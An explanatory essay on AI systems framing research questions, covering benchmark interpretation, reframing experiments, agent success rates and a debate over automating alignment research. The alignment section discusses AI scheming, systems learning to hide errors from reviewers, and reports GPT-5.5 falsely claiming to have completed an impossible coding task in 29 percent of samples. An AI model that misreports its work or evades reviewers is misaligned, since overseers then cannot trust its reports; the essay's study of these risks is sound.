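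Human baselines are especially useful for interpreting a difference between two versions of a test. Cao and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 13 points when a story replaced the bare problem, but their study has no human baseline. If competition students also lost 13 points, the stories would simply be harder. If the students lost only two, the fall would point to a weakness in the language models. A good baseline uses people who do this kind of work and gives them the same information and tools as the language models. Liu, Huang and colleagues' title mentions a comparison with human experts, but their experts graded the reports and didn't write any.

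A problem may have no single right formulation if experts disagree about it. In Gu and colleagues' study of data analysis, experts accepted only 80 percent of one another's choices of variables. If an analysis involves three such choices and the disagreements are independent, an expert would accept all three only about half the time (0.8³). A language model that one expert marks wrong on half of such analyses might therefore be doing as well as another expert. A single answer key is fair when the facts settle the answer, as in a question about the rules of a football league. For other problems, the share of experts who accept the formulation would be a more informative score.

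### A checklist for reading a score

Suppose a company reports that its language model "formulates hospital planning problems with 84 percent accuracy", compared with 76 percent for a rival. The table lists questions a reader should ask, hypothetical answers, and what each answer means.

| Question | Answer | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| What did the language model have to work out? | The prompt asked for an optimization program and supplied all the facts | The score measures translation, not problem recognition |
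| What counted as correct? | The computed optimum matched the answer key | Some correct answers may come from formal models with missing constraints |
| How reliable is the key? | Experts checked 20 answers and found two wrong | About 10 of the 100 answers may be wrong, which is more than the eight-point lead |
| How large was the test? | 100 problems, one attempt each | The true rate could easily be anywhere from 76 to 90 percent, and the lead could be due to chance |
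| Could memorized formulations pass? | The problems came from textbooks, with new numbers | Yes, because the standard formulations still work |
| What happened when the problems changed? | The score fell to 58 percent when testers added one simple rule to each | The language model often fails to adapt a standard formulation |
| How did people do? | Hospital analysts scored 70 percent without a solver | The comparison is unfair to the analysts, because the language model had a solver |

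A hospital could reasonably expect this language model to write a correct program for most standard planning problems that someone has already described in full. But it would have no evidence that the model could tell when the way the hospital pays its physicians is causing long waits.

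## Relying on AI to frame research

A study's frame is its question, measure and formal model. These choices determine what counts as a good result. A researcher who lets an AI system make any of them therefore has less to test the system against than a hospital testing a planning program before using it.

Suppose the clinic's director asks an AI system how to shorten waits, and the system takes "wait" to mean minutes in the waiting room. It recommends booking 4.5 patients an hour instead of five. As the queueing formula predicts, the share of patients who wait more than half an hour falls from 51 to 35 percent. But if five patients an hour still need appointments, the waiting list grows by four people every eight-hour day. After 250 working days, the list is 1,000 people longer. At 36 appointments a day, a new patient then waits about 28 working days longer for an appointment.

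Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer, and the clinic's records will show that patients spend less time in the waiting room. The harm appears only in a number that the study left out. Checks within a study, such as a second calculation, usually expose a wrong calculation, but a wrong frame may conflict only with facts outside the study, so someone has to think of looking there. Language models can write polished answers to the wrong problem, so the quality of the report won't prompt anyone to look.

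### How soon a bad frame would show

The danger of accepting an AI system's frame depends largely on how long a bad one could go unnoticed.

| Research task | How the frame could be wrong | When the error would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how fast a ball lands | The equation ignores the air | At the first measurement |
| Making a program faster | The test data are unlike the data people use | Within days of release |
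| Shortening waits at a clinic | The study ignores the waiting list | After months, if someone tracks the list |
| Choosing which questions a field should study | Nobody works on a more important question | After years, or never |
| Judging whether a powerful AI system is safe to release | The tests don't measure what makes it dangerous | Perhaps only after release |

A researcher can reasonably try an AI system's frame when a bad one would quickly become obvious and do little damage. For cases further down the table, someone who knows the situation needs to judge the frame before work starts.

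People also keep bad frames for a long time without AI. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of flawed scientific judgment. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could correct the mistake because its hypotheses are relatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

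### Experiments on reframing

Few experiments have tested whether language models help people find better frames, and the results aren't encouraging. *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?* (Sood, Wan and colleagues, presented at the computational creativity conference ICCC in 2026) describes a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues in which more than 280 designers reframed problems with help from language models. The designers used the models in three ways, none of which improved the quality of the frames. The most common complaint was that the models' frames were too poor to build on.

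Sood and colleagues ran a smaller study with seven research students from fields including statistics, psychology and biomedical engineering. Each student spent over an hour taking notes on papers they had already read, then wrote three open questions from their own research. The language model GPT-oss-120b answered each question nine times, using each of three methods three times.

The simplest method gave the language model only the student's research interest and question. The second added the student's notes and summaries of the papers. The third used the same material but led the model through four steps adapted from a method for designers: reviewing earlier attempts at the problem, identifying what makes it hard, considering the people and practices involved, and proposing new frames.

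Each student picked the nine most interesting of the 27 answers and then ranked them.

| Method | Picked as interesting, out of 63 | In a student's top three, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17 | 7 |
| Question, notes and papers | 17 | 3 |
| Question, notes and papers, in four steps | 29 | 11 |

Extra context alone didn't help. The four-step method did better. Six of the seven students picked more answers from it than from either of the other methods. But the study doesn't measure how often the answers were good, because every student had to pick nine. One student found only five interesting and lowered their standard to reach nine. The study also had no human-written answers for comparison.

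Students may also find an answer interesting without reframing their research. Five students said their top answers made them rethink their questions to some extent, but Sood and colleagues didn't follow up to see whether anyone changed their research.

The answers that students liked fell into two groups. Some introduced an unfamiliar idea or challenged the student's thinking, such as by suggesting a measure that the statistics student hadn't considered. Others clarified what the student already believed and made them feel they were on the right track. Clarifying answers can help a researcher whose frame is sound, but they could also make a researcher with a bad frame more confident in it. Asking researchers whether an AI system was helpful would not show which of these had happened.

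Many of the rejected answers misread the situation. One took a student's term "M-creativity" to mean "meta-creativity" when it meant "model-creativity", and others assumed information the student didn't have. A student with many philosophical papers said the AI "couldn't really get it".

In Gu and colleagues' earlier study of data analysis, experts accepted far fewer of GPT-4's additional choices than of one another's. GPT-4 is now old, so the gap may have shrunk.

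### A mathematician's experience

Researchers' own accounts can describe situations that experiments haven't covered, though they can't show how common those situations are. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (August 2026) estimates in *Large Language Models in Math* that language models speed up his research by no more than about 15 percent. They save time on coding, formatting and searching the literature, but he never spent much time on those tasks. His own understanding of the mathematics is the main limit on his progress.

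Pixton finds language models good at checking whether a statement he has written down has a simple flaw, a counterexample or a standard proof. They have been much less useful for solving the problems he cares about. Many of these are open-ended, such as finding "a good formula for X", and he finds that language models have some trouble with them. The mathematician has to decide what would make such a formula good, whereas "prove or disprove P" already specifies what counts as success. One of Pixton's favorite AI results, the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, answered a prove-or-disprove question.

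Pixton once suggested an approach to a proof, and a language model returned a four-step argument. The first step contained a useful observation that he had missed, but the other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument himself, and concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest. A researcher could likewise keep a useful idea from an AI system's suggested frame without adopting the whole plan.

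He also finds that writing out a self-contained description of a problem often clears it up before he asks a language model anything. He would lose this benefit if he had the model formulate the problem for him.

Pixton warns that mathematicians work in very different ways and that his experience may not apply to others.

### Tasks that people had already chosen

AI companies have much more data on AI-assisted research, but most of it is about carrying out tasks. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers its own use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents completed research tasks without human help.

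| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves language models to users.

This is rapid progress, but people chose the tasks, so an agent that competently runs an experiment on the wrong question has still completed its task. Researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. If researchers instead began handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

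In a September report in the same series, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that the agents produced. (This says little about how much the agents influence planning, because a plan is much shorter than a program.)

According to the September report, OpenAI estimated success at the time by having an AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks for which it could find evidence of the result. OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. A badly framed task is probably more likely than most to end without a clear result, so this method may exclude many of the cases that matter most for framing. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how often they corrected the aim of the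 work and how often they corrected the code.

Reports on these figures can make agents sound more independent than they are. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long the agents ran, and they may produce little of value in a day of running.

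### AI use and narrower topics

If AI systems were choosing research questions, the effects might show up in what scientists study. For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked at 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

They trained a language model called BERT to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. They compared its decisions with those of experts, who agreed closely with one another, and its F1 score was 0.875. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, about one in eight of the papers it picked out did not use AI, and it missed about one in eight of those that did. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

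Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers. This comparison makes it less likely that AI attracted scientists who were already successful, but it can't rule out differences in funding or ambition.

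More papers per scientist don't necessarily mean faster progress. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison between using AI to speed up science and adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. On that view, asking how scientists can produce more frames the problem badly.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to map each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then sampled batches of papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical batch of AI papers had a spread 4.63 percent smaller than that of other papers. The same pattern appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also associated with 22 percent less engagement among scientists doing follow-on work.

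These results don't show that AI chose the questions. Most of the papers predate the era of chatbots, and the most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. A biologist who uses a neural network to classify pictures of cells, for example, has already decided to study those cells.

Data availability is a more likely explanation, and Hao and colleagues find that AI work moves toward areas with the most data. A scientist who wants to use machine learning needs a topic with plenty of data, so the tool can influence the choice of question without suggesting one. But the same data might have attracted scientists to the topic anyway.

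The study also can't detect most private use of chatbots, including the use that matters most here, which is asking one for a research question. If a chemist does this and doesn't mention AI in the title or abstract, the paper will probably count as a non-AI paper.

The effect of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, also fits the explanation based on data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold thus broadened the range of topics, apparently by supplying information where there had been none. Hill and Stein have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

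### The argument about alignment research

The stakes are higher in alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. AI developers hope to automate much of this research, but people might not discover that a safety study was badly framed until a dangerous system was in use.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is cautiously hopeful. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can check it:

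- "Number-go-up" research succeeds if a clear measure improves.
- Normal science can be tested with experiments or mathematics.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, mostly has to be judged by thinking about it.

Carlsmith expects AI systems' conceptual research to be the hardest of their work to evaluate, because people have a weaker record of progress in that kind of research. But he regards much of alignment research as normal science. If AI systems can safely automate that part, people can use them to run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. For example, the experiments could study whether a system that does well on checkable tasks also behaves well on uncheckable ones, or how AI systems can help people find flaws in other AI systems' work.

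Critics object that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. Suppose two teams repeatedly measure the average wait at the clinic, and one keeps getting 20 minutes while the other keeps getting 35. More data won't resolve the conflict unless someone suspects that one team is counting from the scheduled time and the other from the patient's arrival. An AI system trained to do well in experiments might never learn to suspect this kind of problem.

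Carlsmith can answer that his categories depend on how people check an idea, not on how they come up with it. Once someone suggests that the teams started their clocks at different times, a researcher can confirm it from the records. But this works only for a flaw that someone has named. If an AI system reports no conceptual flaws in a study, the researcher has no specific claim to check.

Another objection is that the help could come too late. Work that makes AI systems more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because researchers can often measure success clearly and recover from failed attempts. Carlsmith shares this worry and argues that his plan also needs developers to restrain the growth of AI capabilities.

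Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. In a May 2026 paper, they argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The assessment would estimate the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and then judge what the results imply about its behavior elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues call choices like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear criteria for success and people's judgment about them is systematically flawed. Deciding which lines of research to pursue is another example.

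AI systems that learn from people's approval will tend to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of their remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss. If the systems also begin to invent ways to measure safety, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that relies on it.

Combining the evidence creates a further problem, because the studies may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. The theory has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, all ten studies will clear the system. The chance that they all clear it is then at least one in 20, although each study may look sound on its own.

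Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also choose bad measures and share assumptions, but they expect AI errors to be harder to find. Their reasons, besides the pressure to please reviewers, are that AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, produce more work than people can read carefully, and may share the same training. These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much worse the errors would be. Its examples from current systems are mostly failures that testers caught, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29 percent of samples that it had completed an impossible coding task.

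Relying on a few decisive studies instead of many overlapping ones would make the evidence easier to combine, but someone has to choose the studies. If an AI agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgment about which evidence matters.

Carlsmith's essay came out a year earlier, but its proposal for experiments on evaluation addresses the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues answer that researchers can't confirm that good performance carries over to uncheckable tasks unless they have some way to evaluate those tasks. They suggest practicing on tasks where the answer is available but hidden from the supervisors. For example, non-experts could supervise work that experts can grade, or agents could continue a finished research project that was not in their training data. Continuing a finished project would also be a good test of framing, provided that the graders accept sensible choices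 the original team didn't make.

For now, Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument where a mistaken safety assessment could lead to catastrophe. Their argument is weaker in fields where a failed experiment does little harm, because researchers can usually reframe a badly framed problem and try again.

### A working procedure

Researchers can still use AI systems to help frame a study if they treat the first suggestion as one option. For the clinic, the procedure could go like this:

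1. Challenge the question before asking for a plan. The director asks what could be wrong with the request for shorter waits, what people have already tried, and who would be worse off if it succeeded.
2. Request rival formulations. These might be a queue, a timetable, and a game in which physicians overbook because the hospital pays them per patient. For each one, the director asks what evidence would count against it.
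3. Have the assumptions listed. The AI system marks which ones come from the clinic's records and which are guesses, and the staff check the guesses that could change the recommendation.
4. Test altered cases. The staff compare the advice for a waiting list of one day with the advice for a list of three months. If booking fewer patients is the answer in both cases, the formal model is ignoring the list.
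5. Make a named person responsible for the choice of frame. That person records why the clinic chose it and what would lead the clinic to drop it.

The evidence for these steps varies.

| Step | Evidence in favor | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge the question | Ahn and colleagues' language models found flawed questions far more often when asked directly | How often they would object to a sound question |
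| Request rivals | The best eight systems in Maloo's study passed 113 tasks between them, and the best single system passed 61 | Whether people can pick the right answer from several |
| List assumptions | Ge and colleagues' running list of gaps raised one system's success from 51 to 68 percent | Whether it works with real clients, who may not know the answers |
| Test altered cases | Changing the numbers and re-solving raised Claude Opus's score on retail problems from 23 to 31 percent | Whether it can expose a wrong question as well as a missing constraint |
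| Name a responsible person | Mainly reasons of principle | Whether it leads to better frames |

Students in Sood and colleagues' study preferred answers that came after a review of earlier attempts and obstacles, which gives some support to the order of the steps. Gu and colleagues found that the systems they tested tended to repeat basic analyses, which suggests that asking the same system again isn't enough to get real alternatives. A researcher should explicitly ask for a different approach or use a different system. It also helps to ask a colleague who hasn't seen the AI system's answer.

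Creating the altered cases requires some outside knowledge. The queueing formula does not include the length of the waiting list, so someone has to think of varying that length. A receptionist who hears the complaints may be more useful for this than another language model.

Many scientists appear to want a person in charge. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from November 2026, draws on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. Ai2 argues that scientists remain responsible for work they delegate, including checking whether an AI system has overlooked conflicting evidence. The interviews don't show that human control prevents bad framing.

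Naming a person can also become a formality, particularly if AI systems produce more plans than anyone can read. That person's job is more manageable if they set a date and a specific check before the work starts. At the clinic, the check could be the length of the waiting list after three months. By then, the plan to book fewer patients would have added about 250 people to the list.
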